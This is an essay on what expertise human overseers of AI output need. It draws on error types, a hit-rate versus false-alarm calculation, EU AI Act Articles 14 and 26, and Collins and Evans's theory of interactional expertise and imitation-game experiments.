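# What kind of expertise do AI overseers need?

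## What AI overseers do and what counts as catching an error

An AI overseer is a person who judges what an AI system produces or does, and who can accept, correct or reject it. Examples include a radiologist who checks a program's reading of a scan, a contract worker who scores chatbot answers, and an engineer who reviews AI-written code. Overseers often check work that they could not have done themselves. How much this matters is unsettled, and the evidence comes mostly from experiments on people judging AI output. Part of the vocabulary for the question comes from the sociologists of science Harry Collins and Robert Evans, who distinguish the ability to do a field's work from interactional expertise, a fluent understanding of the field's language that people can gain from long contact with practitioners.

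In December 2024 Google stopped letting one group of overseers skip tasks outside their expertise. These overseers are contractors hired by GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi, to rate answers from Google's chatbot Gemini for qualities such as truthfulness. Android Authority reported that raters had previously been instructed to skip any task for which they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)". Under the new directive, described in Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area*, a rater with no medical background had to rate an answer about cardiology if assigned one. Google responded, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, that raters should score only the parts they understand and that they also judge style and format.

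The defence is partly right, because someone who knows no cardiology can still see that an answer misses the question or contradicts itself. But they probably cannot see that a dose is ten times too high. The subjects can also be serious. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* retells the account of a rater who worked under time pressure on material about chemotherapy for bladder cancer and imagined a newly diagnosed patient looking up the text she was editing.

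### The overseer's jobs

The Gemini contractors rate outputs. A rater scores an answer or picks the better of two, and the developer uses the scores to train a model or measure its performance. Google told Engadget that its raters' scores "do not directly impact our algorithms" but in aggregate help measure how well its systems work. Aggregation makes one rater's mistakes fairly harmless, because mistakes in different directions cancel out, but it does not correct mistakes that raters share. If most people without medical training prefer a confident wrong answer to a hedged right one, the average score will also favour the wrong answer.

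Mistakes matter more when overseers approve outputs in use, because each decision affects somebody. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe software that checks CT scans of the head for bleeding. A radiologist or emergency doctor reviews what the software flags and decides on treatment, and a senior radiologist audits the decisions. Some writers would call only the senior radiologist an overseer. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) reserves the word for a person who can intervene but isn't needed for every decision, and who has been systematically prepared to intervene. That distinction has legal uses, but both doctors have to notice when a reading is wrong, so the question of expertise is much the same for each.

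The third job is auditing the finished work of an agent, an AI system that carries out a many-step task on its own. The auditor receives a result and perhaps a log. The log may be longer than anyone can read, and the mistake may lie in a step that doesn't show in the result. Watching the agent live is not obviously better. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal paper, calls it naive to assume that overseers can follow an agent's conduct in real time and that someone can always halt or reverse what it does. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that an overseer who only reacts runs into structural limits, and proposes spreading the work across task specification, the run itself and an inspection afterwards.

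Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems that know or can do more than they do. In one method, debate, two models argue for rival answers to a question and a person decides which made the better case. Each model has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes, and proponents hope that the judge, who doesn't have to solve the problem, can follow an exposed mistake more easily than find it. In another method, a second model criticises the first one's work before a person sees it. With these methods, the overseer needs to be good at judging whether a claimed mistake is real, rather than at finding mistakes.

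An overseer needs more than expertise. At a seminar reported in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, Markus Langer and Sarah Sterz listed three conditions for effective oversight: enough control over the system and its effects, "suitable epistemic access" to the situation, and intentions that fit the role. Expertise bears on the second condition, which concerns what the overseer can know. A cardiologist with no authority to stop a system cannot oversee it effectively, however much she knows. Organisations can also divide the knowledge among several people. In Gaube and colleagues' scheme, an operator may watch individual outputs while a domain expert handles borderline cases and developers look for trends.

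### What it takes to see an error

Overseers need more knowledge to find some errors than others. For example, a Gemini rater might be given a model's answer to a question about heart disease.

An invented source is usually the easiest error to find. If the answer cites a trial that no journal published, anyone with a search engine can discover this in a few minutes. It takes more work to find that a real trial does not support the claim, because the overseer has to read and understand the paper. False facts can also be easy to check. Anyone can compare a dose with the one in a drug reference book, but nobody looks up every sentence, and a good part of what a knowledgeable reader contributes is suspecting which ones are wrong.

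Outdated claims are harder to catch, because looking them up can mislead. Doctors once advised many healthy older people to take aspirin daily to prevent a first heart attack. Since 2022, the US Preventive Services Task Force has recommended against starting it at 60 or over. A search will still turn up many pages that agree with an answer repeating the old advice, so the overseer has to know, or think to ask, whether medical advice has changed.

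Some reasoning errors show in the form of the argument, such as a sum that does not add up or a conclusion that contradicts a premise, and a careful outsider can catch them. Catching others requires knowledge of the subject. A July 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, summarised by Epocrates, tested chatbots on colorectal cancer and found that, under constrained prompts, they often matched keywords when the question called for working through the physiology. The models included ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer ones have since replaced, but the type of error is still instructive because an answer built on keywords can read like any other clinical argument. To notice this error, the overseer has to work through the physiology, or at least know that the question requires it.

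Checking each statement in an answer does not reveal what the answer omits. Suppose a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks about painkillers, and the answer discusses ibuprofen accurately but never mentions that the combination raises the risk of bleeding. Every sentence would pass a fact-check, and only a reader who already knows what such an answer must contain will notice the omission. Studies of accuracy tend to group omissions with other errors. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports on an audit in which researchers questioned five chatbots in February 2025 and found half the answers "inaccurate and incomplete". The figure is out of date for current models. Even when it was new, a hospital could not have used it to decide whom to hire as a checker, because detecting inaccuracy and detecting incompleteness require different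 abilities.

Poor judgement about what matters is probably the most demanding kind of error to catch. An answer may contain only true statements and real sources, leave out nothing important, and still give a small, badly run trial the same weight as the large one that changed practice. The overseer can't look this mistake up in a reference book and needs a sense of which results people in the field take seriously. The idea of interactional expertise looks most promising for errors of this kind.

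An overseer's ability to catch errors therefore varies with the type of error. An overseer may find nearly all the invented references in a batch of answers but almost none of the omissions, so a measured success rate holds only for the mix of errors in the test.

### Hits, false alarms and the deference baseline

Two rates describe how an overseer performs on a set of outputs. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer rejects, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the overseer rejects. Both are needed, because an overseer who rejects everything has a perfect hit rate. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies, which can happen when an overseer rejects correct outputs. The natural comparison is with the deference baseline, the accuracy reached by accepting every output.

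Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with two possible answers, and gets 90 right. Rejecting one answer means choosing the other, so an overseer with a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 10% corrects 6 of the 10 wrong answers but makes 9 of the 90 right ones wrong. The number of right answers falls from 90 to 87, even though the overseer catches most of the model's errors.

In general, let *p* be the model's accuracy, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false alarm rate. The accuracy after oversight is

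*p* − *pf* + (1 − *p*)*h*

which exceeds *p* only when (1 − *p*)*h* is greater than *pf*, or

*f* < *h* × (1 − *p*)/*p*.

For a model that is right 90 times in 100, the fraction (1 − *p*)/*p* is one ninth. The false alarm rate must therefore be below one ninth of the hit rate, which for this overseer means below about 6.7%. For a model that is right 99 times in 100 the fraction falls to one ninety-ninth, and the limit to about 0.6%. The same overseer, given models of different quality, does this to 1,000 answers:

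| Right before oversight | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Right after oversight | False alarm rate needed to beat deference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 240 | 60 | 780 | below 40% |
| 900 | 60 | 90 | 870 | below 6.7% |
| 990 | 6 | 99 | 897 | below 0.6% |

The overseer helps a lot with the weakest model. The benefit disappears once the model is right about 86% of the time, and after that each improvement in the model makes the overseer more harmful. Even a person who caught every error of the 99% model would be worth having only if they wrongly rejected fewer than one in 99 right answers. In general, more than half of an overseer's rejections must be correct for the overseer to help. This overseer's rejections are correct in 6 of 15 cases with the 90% model and 6 of 105 with the 99% model.

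The calculation favors the overseer by holding the hit rate at 60% throughout, although the errors that remain in a better model may well be the hardest to see. It also assumes that every hit produces a right answer, which is true only when there are two choices. With an open question, an overseer who rejects a wrong answer still has to find a right one. If that succeeds half the time, the permitted false alarm rate halves as well. The calculation is too strict, however, in treating every rejection as final. In practice, an overseer can often send a doubtful output to a colleague, and then a false alarm takes some of the colleague's time but doesn't spoil a right answer.

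Accuracy counts a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad, so it is the wrong measure when the error does serious or irreversible harm and the false alarm only causes delay. If the CT software wrongly reports no bleeding and a doctor accepts the report, the patient may die. If the software is right and the doctor doubts it, the result is usually a second reading. With the 90% model, the overseer described above catches 6 errors and raises 9 false alarms, so the oversight is worthwhile if a missed error is more than 1.5 times as harmful as a false alarm. With the 99% model, a missed error must be more than 16.5 times as harmful. A missed haemorrhage surely is, but a clumsy sentence in a marketing email is not.

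False alarms matter even when missing an error would do great harm. At 99% accuracy, a colleague who receives this overseer's doubtful cases sees between 16 and 17 sound outputs for each faulty one, and may start approving them without careful checking. Gaube and colleagues also count unnecessary medical interventions among the risks in the CT example. It is therefore sensible to measure the total expected harm from both kinds of mistake, along with the time that checking takes.

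### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes certain uses, such as recruitment, and certain AI components of regulated products, such as medical devices. The current text of Article 14, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the provider (the developer) to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's capacities and limitations, detect anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

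According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers, the organisations that use a system, must give oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and must support them. For remote biometric identification, Article 14 also requires at least two such people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

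This idea of oversight is narrower than the range of jobs above. At the seminar that Langer and colleagues report, the lawyer Anne Lauber-Rönsberg pointed out that Articles 14 and 26 concern people who can intervene while a system is in use. On that reading, the articles don't cover the Gemini raters or an auditor who sees an agent's work only after the run is over.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment of July 2026, postponed both articles without changing their wording. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I. The amendment also allows the Commission to limit some articles, including Article 14, for some of those products where the product's own safety law already gives equal or better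 protection. Article 26 is not among the articles the Commission may limit in this way.

The amendment changed the substance of Article 4, which covers all AI systems, high-risk or not, and has applied since February 2025. The article used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, roughly the knowledge to use AI systems sensibly and understand their risks. They must now "take measures to support the development" of that literacy, but need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". One reason for the change, according to the amendment's preamble, is the burden on smaller companies.

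None of these articles specifies what kind of competence an overseer needs. Recital 91, as printed on ai-act-law.eu, describes the deployer's duty as finding people with the necessary competence, "in particular an adequate level of AI literacy". Cabral (2025), a legal commentator writing before the amendment, concluded that an overseer must have specialised knowledge of the system, well beyond the literacy that Article 4 then required of ordinary staff. Both refer to knowledge of the AI system, and neither mentions knowledge of the field where it is used, such as cardiology or hiring. Article 14 may still imply a need for that knowledge, because a person who cannot read a scan will struggle to detect an anomalous reading of one, but the Act leaves deployers to infer this.

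Guidance has not yet filled the gap. When Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), revised its guideline on human oversight in December 2025, the European technical standard on the subject was still in preparation. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a paper from November 2026, turns the Act into a list of questions for employers, one of which is what level of AI literacy overseers need. Enforcement may not supply an answer either. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) notes that an outsider can see whether an organisation appointed and trained someone, but calls this a poor proxy for effective oversight. A hospital could meet that visible standard by appointing either a software specialist who has never read a scan or a radiologist with an afternoon's training in the software, and the two would miss very different errors.

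## Interactional and contributory expertise

Collins and Evans use the term "contributory expertise" for the ability to do a field's work to the standard of its practitioners, as a radiologist can read a scan. An administrator who has spent ten years in radiologists' meetings may have only interactional expertise, which means she can follow an argument about a scan and ask a question that changes it, but cannot read the scan herself. If interactional expertise is enough to catch a model's errors, organisations can choose overseers from a much larger group than practitioners.

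In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) define interactional expertise as the ability to speak a "practice language", the language that goes with a practice such as tennis or physics. Practitioners speak it too, so every contributory expert also has interactional expertise, although some explain themselves so badly that it seldom shows. People who have only the language, such as high-level journalists or coaches who never played the sport, are "special interactional experts". Collins and Evans also think that ordinary social life rests on a milder form of interactional expertise, which lets men and women, for instance, understand experiences they cannot share. Special interactional experts are the important case for oversight.

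### The ladder of expertise

Collins and Evans arrange the kinds of expertise in what they call a periodic table. One row lists successive levels of expertise. *Spot the physicist*, Physics World's review of their 2007 book *Rethinking Expertise*, describes these levels in plain terms.

| Kind of knowledge | Where it comes from | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Beer-mat knowledge | An isolated fact | Answering a pub quiz question |
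| Popular understanding | Serious journalism and popular books | Explaining the main idea |
| Primary source knowledge | The field's research papers | Reporting what the papers claim |
| Interactional expertise | Long conversation with practitioners | Discussing and judging technical arguments |
| Contributory expertise | Training and work in the field | Doing the work |

The largest step is from primary source knowledge to interactional expertise. A person can get as far as primary source knowledge with only a general education, a library and persistence. According to Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, stopping there is a problem because professionals ignore some papers that look just like the others in a journal.

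His usual example comes from the physics of gravitational waves, which are ripples in space. In 1996 Joe Weber, a physicist who had claimed to detect these waves with metal bars, published a paper linking his old detections to gamma-ray bursts. By then he had lost his credibility. Collins (2016), in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*, recalls asking scientists what they thought of the paper and finding that only he had read it. An outsider who found the paper in a library could not have known this. If a chatbot cited it as good evidence, a diligent fact-checker would find a real article in a real journal that supports the claim, and would approve the answer.

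### Tacit knowledge and the separation principle

Most of what the library reader lacks is tacit knowledge, which people use but have not put into words, or cannot. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) gives the example of native speakers, who form acceptable sentences without knowing how they do it. He says people pass on such abilities only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation, and he thinks parts of experimental science are similar.

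Many philosophers have tied tacit knowledge to the body. Hubert Dreyfus argued that computers could not have human-like intelligence unless they had bodies and could use them to move around and experience the world. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat answered with the case of Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was almost totally disabled from birth but, by Sacks's account, completely fluent in conversation.

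Collins tried to settle the dispute by treating groups and individuals separately. A group cannot develop a language for chairs unless its members sit on them, and lions, whose knees bend differently, would never sit on chairs. But a talking lion cub raised among people would learn what a chair is by picking up their language. Collins and Evans now call this the separation principle. A group needs both language and practice to form its understanding of the world, but an individual can acquire that understanding through the language alone.

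Collins and Evans claim that conversation can give someone an understanding of a practice that is as good as a practitioner's for making technical judgements. Nearly all of the principle's potential value for oversight depends on this claim. The principle does not imply that people can learn to do things by talking about them, so someone who has only talked about tennis would still be unable to play it.

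Collins's best argument for interactional expertise concerns the division of labour. Nobody in a large physics project does all of its work. One specialist designs mirror suspensions and another analyses data, and they coordinate by talking, so each must understand much work they have never done. A sociologist who joins the conversation practises none of the specialties, but a newcomer to the field will also learn only one or two of them. The argument shows that people can understand more than they practise. It is less convincing about how much an outsider can understand, because the suspension designer and the data analyst share a training in physics, which presumably helps each to understand the other.

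According to the strong interactional hypothesis, the boldest version of the idea, a person with only interactional expertise can in principle become so fluent that no test involving language alone will distinguish them from a contributory expert. Collins gives the example of someone blind and in a wheelchair from birth who talks at length with tennis players. If the hypothesis is right, this person could come to understand tennis as well as someone who had played it all their life.

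Collins and Evans offer the hypothesis as a bold conjecture, to encourage experiments, and admit that it is hard to prove or disprove. A defender can explain a failed test by saying the person had not talked to practitioners for long enough, and a critic can explain a passed test by saying the person learned from something besides talk. Rodrigo Ribeiro, who once worked with them, has found that people with more physical exposure to a practice tend to understand it better, but more exposure usually also brings more conversation. Collins and Evans have since conceded that some conditions present from birth may affect how the brain develops and so what a person can later understand.

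### Collins's argument with Barry Barish

Collins developed the idea while studying the physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves. From the mid-1990s he went to most of their conferences, and he found that he could talk physics with them although he couldn't do their calculations or build their apparatus. In 2000 he had a heated argument with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, about whether the project's scientists understood noise well enough to build detectors with 4-kilometre arms, or needed more research on a prototype with 40-metre arms. Collins and Evans reprint part of the transcript with Collins's notes.

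LIGO's detectors are interferometers. Each splits a laser beam, sends the halves down two arms at right angles, reflects them from mirrors and recombines them. A passing gravitational wave stretches one arm and shortens the other by a tiny fraction of its length, which alters the recombined light. This fraction does not depend on the arm's length, so a 4,000-metre arm changes by 100 times as much as a 40-metre arm. Noise is anything else that alters the light, such as ground vibration.

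Barish argued that the prototype had already reduced noise to the level LIGO required, and that the longer arms would improve sensitivity a hundredfold, from about 10⁻¹⁹ to the planned 10⁻²¹. If he was right, no unknown source of noise could be large enough to matter. Barish said there might be a factor of two to find, but not a factor of 20. In his notes, Collins calls this point a "killer" on the face of it, and challenges readers to work out a reply before they read on.

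He replied by asking how the prototype had been set up, and whether it had used power recycling. Power recycling uses an extra mirror to send light that would otherwise leave the interferometer back into it, so that more light circulates. Barish said the prototype had not used it. Collins then asked why LIGO would need power recycling if the only difference was length.

The answer has to do with shot noise. Light arrives as separate photons, at random moments. If a detector receives *N* photons on average in some interval, the actual number varies by about √*N*, so the variation relative to the total is

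√*N* / *N* = 1/√*N*.

A hundred times as much light therefore makes this relative variation ten times smaller. Barish explained that "we need more light in the big interferometer" to keep shot noise within its limit. LIGO would thus differ from the prototype in more than length, because it would run in a configuration that the prototype had not fully explored. Barish replied "Of course" when Collins asked whether some noise might depend on the configuration.

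Barish kept his conclusion. He said such noise would be "technical" rather than "fundamental", because it would depend on how well engineers made the light bounce around. Technical noise was boring and took hard work, he thought, but it was no reason to doubt the design. Collins answered that Robbie Vogt, LIGO's previous director, had seen unexpected noise appear whenever the configuration changed, but Barish classed that as technical too.

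Collins needed to know that LIGO would use power recycling, that a test without it might leave something out, and whose experience supported the worry, but he didn't need to calculate anything. A reader who had followed Barish's reasoning perfectly would probably not have thought to ask. Collins and Evans warn that a clear explanation of science can make people feel they understand it when they do not, and an overseer who reads a model's clear explanation of its own answer runs the same risk.

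But Collins based his case on the arguments of Bob Spero, a LIGO scientist who disagreed with the project's direction, so the exchange is better evidence that he could use and extend an insider's objection than that he could have come up with one himself. Barish also turned out to be right about the outcome, since LIGO reached its planned sensitivity in 2005. If Collins had had the power to stop construction and had used it, his well-informed objection would have been a false alarm.

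Collins claimed no such power. In his 2004 book *Gravity's Shadow*, he wrote that he was not really contradicting Barish, because "nothing turns on what I think". Barish had to act on his judgement and answer for it, as scientists must even when they might be wrong. Collins and Evans stress that this reason is sociological, because it concerns people's roles and responsibilities and does not assume that Collins understood less. He allowed one possible exception. If strong gravitational waves and living near power lines together caused cancer, the public would have a stake in the physicists' uncertainty, and interactional experts' views might deserve more weight. Even then, Collins and Evans expect that physicists would keep their view of the evidence and report its uncertainties more cautiously.

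An AI overseer, unlike Collins, has the authority to reject outputs. An overseer with Collins's knowledge would therefore have decision rights that he thought should stay with practitioners. An organisation could keep his division of roles by letting the overseer question an output and having a practitioner decide whether to accept it, but it would then need the practitioner as well.

### The imitation games

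To test for interactional expertise, Collins and Evans adapted the imitation game, the parlour game on which Alan Turing based his test of machine intelligence. A judge who belongs to a group questions two hidden people, one who also belongs to it and one who pretends to, and tries to tell from their answers which is which. If the pretender has thoroughly learned the group's language, the judge should do no better than chance.

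Collins, Evans, Ribeiro and Martin Hall published the first experiments, on colour blindness and perfect pitch, in 2006. The experiments compare how well each group imitates the other. Colour-blind people spend their lives among people who see and talk about colours, so they should pass easily as colour perceivers. Colour perceivers rarely hear colour-blind people discuss their experience, so they should do worse in the opposite role. People with perfect pitch, who can name a note on hearing it, are a minority living among people who lack the ability, so they should be the better imitators. Collins and Evans report that judges could not distinguish the colour-blind players from colour perceivers, in a passage quoted in Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008). Collins counts these experiments as support for the theory.

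In a later experiment, blind players passed as sighted 86% of the time, while sighted players passed as blind 13% of the time.

These experiments used few participants, and a larger number of judges might have been able to tell the groups apart. They also stretch the word "expertise". A review of *Rethinking Expertise* in American Scientist (2008) found it strange to treat normal colour vision as a form of contributory expertise. The objection matters for oversight because colour-blind people learn to talk about colour from everyone around them, all their lives, and nobody learns a subject like cardiology that way.

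#### Crossing a street

*The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison of blind and sighted people under tighter control. Eight blind and eight sighted people imagined crossing a road at traffic lights and described aloud what they would notice and decide, once truthfully and once pretending to belong to the other group. Judges then read or listened to the 32 descriptions one at a time and decided whether each was genuine. The judges were 46 blind people, 136 sighted people with little contact with blind people, and 39 sighted mobility specialists, who teach blind people to get around.

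The researchers measured how well judges told genuine descriptions from pretended ones with a quantity called *d*′:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *H* is the share of genuine descriptions that a judge calls genuine, and *F* is the share of pretended ones that the judge calls genuine. The function *z* converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A judge who guesses scores 0, and a judge who scores 1 and favours neither answer is right about 69% of the time.

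| Judges | Telling blind people from sighted pretenders | Telling sighted people from blind pretenders |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Mobility specialists | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Other sighted people | 0.44 | 0.67 |

As the theory predicts, blind judges were best at exposing sighted pretenders. The theory also predicts that blind people, after a lifetime among sighted people, should be able to pass as sighted, but sighted judges exposed them at a rate clearly above chance. Only the blind judges failed to do reliably better than guessing at exposing blind pretenders. Arsal and colleagues suggest that Dreyfus may have been partly right, because sighted people can close their eyes and learn something of what blindness is like, but people blind from birth have never seen.

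The result counts against the strong interactional hypothesis but does not refute it. Seven of the eight blind speakers had been blind from birth, and Collins and Evans now expect limits in such cases. The blind speakers always gave their genuine description before the pretended one, and the sighted speakers did the reverse, so the order may have affected the comparison. Judges also had only one prepared answer and could not ask follow-up questions, which makes their detection of blind pretenders more impressive because they had less information than judges in the original game.

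The mobility specialists, the most interesting group for oversight, had master's degrees in the subject and a median of 13 years' experience, yet their advantage over other sighted judges in spotting sighted pretenders was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.076). With only 39 specialists, the study could have missed a real advantage. Even so, years of professional contact with a group evidently do not guarantee skill at recognizing what its members would say. Mobility specialists may spend those years teaching, which gives them fewer chances to listen than Collins had in his open-ended conversations with physicists.

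#### Collins as a physicist

Collins also took the test. A gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven technical questions, and a second physicist and Collins answered them by email through an intermediary. Nine more physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was Collins's. Seven said they could not tell which was his, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

Popular accounts often misdescribe the test. Only two of the nine judges chose the wrong man, and Collins insists that the test was a demonstration of understanding, "not a hoax". But *Nature* reported it in 2006 under the headline "Sociologist fools physics judges", which suggests a trick that most of the judges fell for. The test used only one physicist, but the Physics World review describes it as a game that hid a sociologist among several physicists.

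The organisers also banned mathematical questions and avoided personal ones, such as who had supervised the players' doctorates. They edited the answers to remove signs of style, so the judges had to concentrate on substance. Collins defends the ban on mathematics by saying that in the meetings he attended, physicists made technical decisions by discussing the results of calculations rather than doing them. Physics World's reviewer was unpersuaded and asked an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, who said that mathematics was central to his work. Collins and the physicist can both be right, because a physicist may need mathematics to reach a result but only words to discuss it. But a test without mathematics cannot show whether Collins would have noticed a mistake in a derivation.

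The nine judges all read the same fourteen answers, so their verdicts don't amount to nine separate trials, and harder questions might have given Collins away. *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise* (Plaisance and Kennedy, 2014) reports that Evans, who knew a lot about the subject but had not spent years with physicists, failed the test. That comparison makes Collins's result more persuasive. Two cases prove little, but they fit the claim that immersion gives people something that study doesn't.

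Language models have since made such tests harder to interpret. In 2016 Collins called fluent speech by computers "a distant dream". Models now discuss technical subjects fluently after training largely on text, without spending time among practitioners. An employer can no longer infer from a candidate's fluent written answers that the candidate spent years among practitioners, because a model may have written them. A live conversation with the candidate would be a better test of that experience.

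### How much is enough

Few people could match Collins's decade of immersion, and interactional expertise comes in degrees. Collins and Evans therefore propose four questions to set a minimum:

1. Could the person pass an imitation game, or at least an imaginary one under ideal conditions? If not, where would they fail, and would those failures undermine the work that relies on their expertise?
2. How much time has the person spent in conversation with the field's core group of specialists?
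3. Does the definition in use ever exclude anyone, or does it always admit more people to the technical discussion?
4. Does the person know, without a formal explanation, which publications in the field are credible?

The third question is about definitions, and Collins and Evans use the MMR vaccine as their test case. Some parents saw their children develop symptoms of autism soon after the vaccination and came to believe that the vaccine was the cause. They had a huge stake in the matter, and many held strong and detailed opinions. Collins and Evans argue that none of this gave them the expertise to judge whether the vaccine causes autism, and that any definition that implies it did is too loose. Papers like Weber's prompted the fourth question.

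The questions have no pass mark. Collins and Evans mention immersion that lasts a lifetime, ten years, or the one or two years of an ordinary field study, and ask only that people state which applies. The question about failures is probably the most useful for choosing an overseer, because it concerns particular gaps. An administrator who has worked with radiologists for years might easily discuss the merits of a scanner but be unable to follow an argument about a faint shadow. That person could reasonably review a model's advice on buying equipment, but not its readings of scans.

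### Disputes over the definition

Plaisance and Kennedy think that Collins and Evans have made the notion of interactional expertise too narrow. They prefer Collins and Evans's 2002 definition, which required only enough expertise to "interact interestingly" with practitioners and carry out a sociological analysis. Their main example is the AIDS activists of the 1980s and 1990s, who learned the language of medical research and persuaded scientists to change how they tested drugs. These activists might well have failed an imitation game, because they talked differently from doctors and openly criticised them. Plaisance and Kennedy argue that this difference made the activists valuable. If scientists listen only to outsiders who sound like scientists, they will miss the people most likely to question their assumptions.

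Collins and Evans reply that they use the game as a standard against which people can measure themselves, and never made passing it a condition. They add that they wrote the 2002 definition to persuade fellow sociologists to take expertise seriously, not to decide who should have a say in technical matters. They fear an "interactional expertise lite" that would admit anyone with an interesting opinion, including the MMR parents. They also point out that outsiders often contribute because they have a different contributory expertise. When radioactive fallout from Chernobyl reached the hills of Cumbria in north-west England, sheep farmers there knew things about sheep that the government's scientists did not, and they didn't need to be fluent in physics to contribute.

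The two sides are partly answering different questions. Plaisance and Kennedy ask who can improve a discussion, and an unusual perspective helps with that even if the person misses many errors. An overseer who approves outputs one by one has to be reliable, which favours the stricter definition. The looser definition suits a panel that reviews how a developer tests its models, where one good question about a neglected group of patients could be very valuable.

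Other critics think the notion is too broad. Selinger and Mix (2004), in *On interactional expertise*, object that it puts activists, sociologists, critics, journalists and some science administrators on the same level. These people may all talk well about a science, but they learned to do so for different purposes and probably know different things. Collins and Evans later distinguished kinds and degrees of interactional expertise, which partly answers this complaint.

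Mads Goddiksen's *Clarifying Interactional and Contributory Expertise* (2014) objected that the two notions are inconsistent. According to Collins and Evans, Goddiksen treated the imitation game as part of the definition of interactional expertise and allowed that people could gain it through ordinary classroom education. They reply that classrooms teach a classroom version of science. Students do not hear researchers argue over unfinished results, so they miss the tacit knowledge that the definition is meant to capture.

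That reply deals with the classroom, but the wording did change. The 2007 book defined interactional expertise as expertise in a language "in the absence of expertise in its practice", which rules out practitioners, while the 2015 definition includes them. Collins and Evans introduced the term "special interactional expert" for the older meaning. Anyone who claims that interactional expertise is enough for oversight needs to use that meaning, because otherwise the success of practitioners would count as evidence for the claim.

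The American Scientist reviewer made the more practical objection that Collins and Evans's scheme makes sense when one specialty is plainly relevant, but real disputes often involve several. In the lawsuits over whether Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, caused birth defects, judges had to decide whether to hear from epidemiologists, animal researchers, structural chemists and specialists in combining the results of many studies. A judge with interactional expertise in one of these fields would not have known from it how much weight to give the others.

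*Expertise revisited II* (Collins, Evans and Weinel, 2016) deals with such cases by introducing the term "target expertise" for all the specialties a problem requires. Choosing those specialties is itself a technical task. In the Cumbrian case, scientists saw a problem about radioactive isotopes in soil and vegetation, so they had no reason to consult farmers. If they had seen it as a problem about the ecology of sheep farming on radioactive pastures, the farmers would have belonged among the experts.

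Collins and colleagues would leave the choice to contributory experts from the relevant fields, with help from social scientists who understand expertise. This is somewhat circular, because someone must decide which fields are relevant before picking those experts. An AI overseer faces the same problem on a smaller scale. A single chatbot answer about a heart drug may depend on cardiology, pharmacology and statistics, and an overseer fluent in cardiology may not realise that the weak point is statistical.

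The same reviewer asked who counts as a contributor, given that technicians, clerks and patent lawyers also help to produce a discovery. In reply, Collins and colleagues give the example of a driver who delivers heating fuel to a laboratory. The laboratory could not run without the fuel, but the driver and the scientists don't need to understand each other's specialist work, so the driver supports the science without being an expert in it.

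### Reviewers, critics and programmers

Peer reviewers are the nearest traditional equivalent of an AI overseer. Collins regards peer review as a use of interactional expertise, since reviewers have rarely practised the exact technique they are judging. Physics World's reviewer disagrees, and would rather trust a physicist from another field than a sociologist who could pass the imitation game. The physicist would bring general skill in mathematics, instruments and data, which seems an advantage in finding faulty calculations. Those skills may help less in judging what specialists take seriously. In a small test in 2015, Collins marked answers from specialists and outsiders, and separated the two groups more sharply than two physicists from other fields did.

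Reviewers also blur the line between interactional and contributory expertise. If a reviewer finds a flaw and the author corrects it, the reviewer has contributed to the science. Collins and colleagues admit they have not worked out where the boundary lies in this case or in literary criticism, but suggest that such puzzles irritate philosophers without causing serious trouble in practice.

Whether a literary critic has contributory expertise depends on the field. A critic who has never written a novel may have only interactional expertise in novel writing but contributory expertise in criticism, which has its own training and standards. Checking AI output could also be a practice with its own training and standards. An experienced checker who cannot practice cardiology might still be skilled at checking, in which case "non-practitioner" would be a misleading description.

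The boundary between language and practice causes more trouble in fields whose work consists largely of writing symbols. The strong interactional hypothesis is about tests that involve language alone. In physics, a judge who may not ask for mathematics still has plenty to ask about. In mathematics, the judge could ask for a written proof of a small theorem. If that proof counts as language, the hypothesis implies that someone who cannot do mathematics could produce one, which is absurd. The test therefore has to treat proofs as practice and exclude them, so it can cover only knowledge of which problems matter, which methods tend to work and whose results mathematicians trust.

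Programming expertise divides in much the same way. A product manager who has sat through years of design meetings may be able to explain why a proposed database will cause trouble as the number of users grows. To find out whether a particular loop ever stops, someone has to trace the code line by line, which is itself part of a programmer's work.

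## Recognising a wrong answer without being able to produce a right one

An organisation that wants overseers like Collins, who can discuss a field but not practise it, could defend the choice with a short argument:

1. Many serious errors are visible only against a field's unwritten standards.
2. Interactional expertise carries those standards.
3. Applying them does not require the ability to practise.

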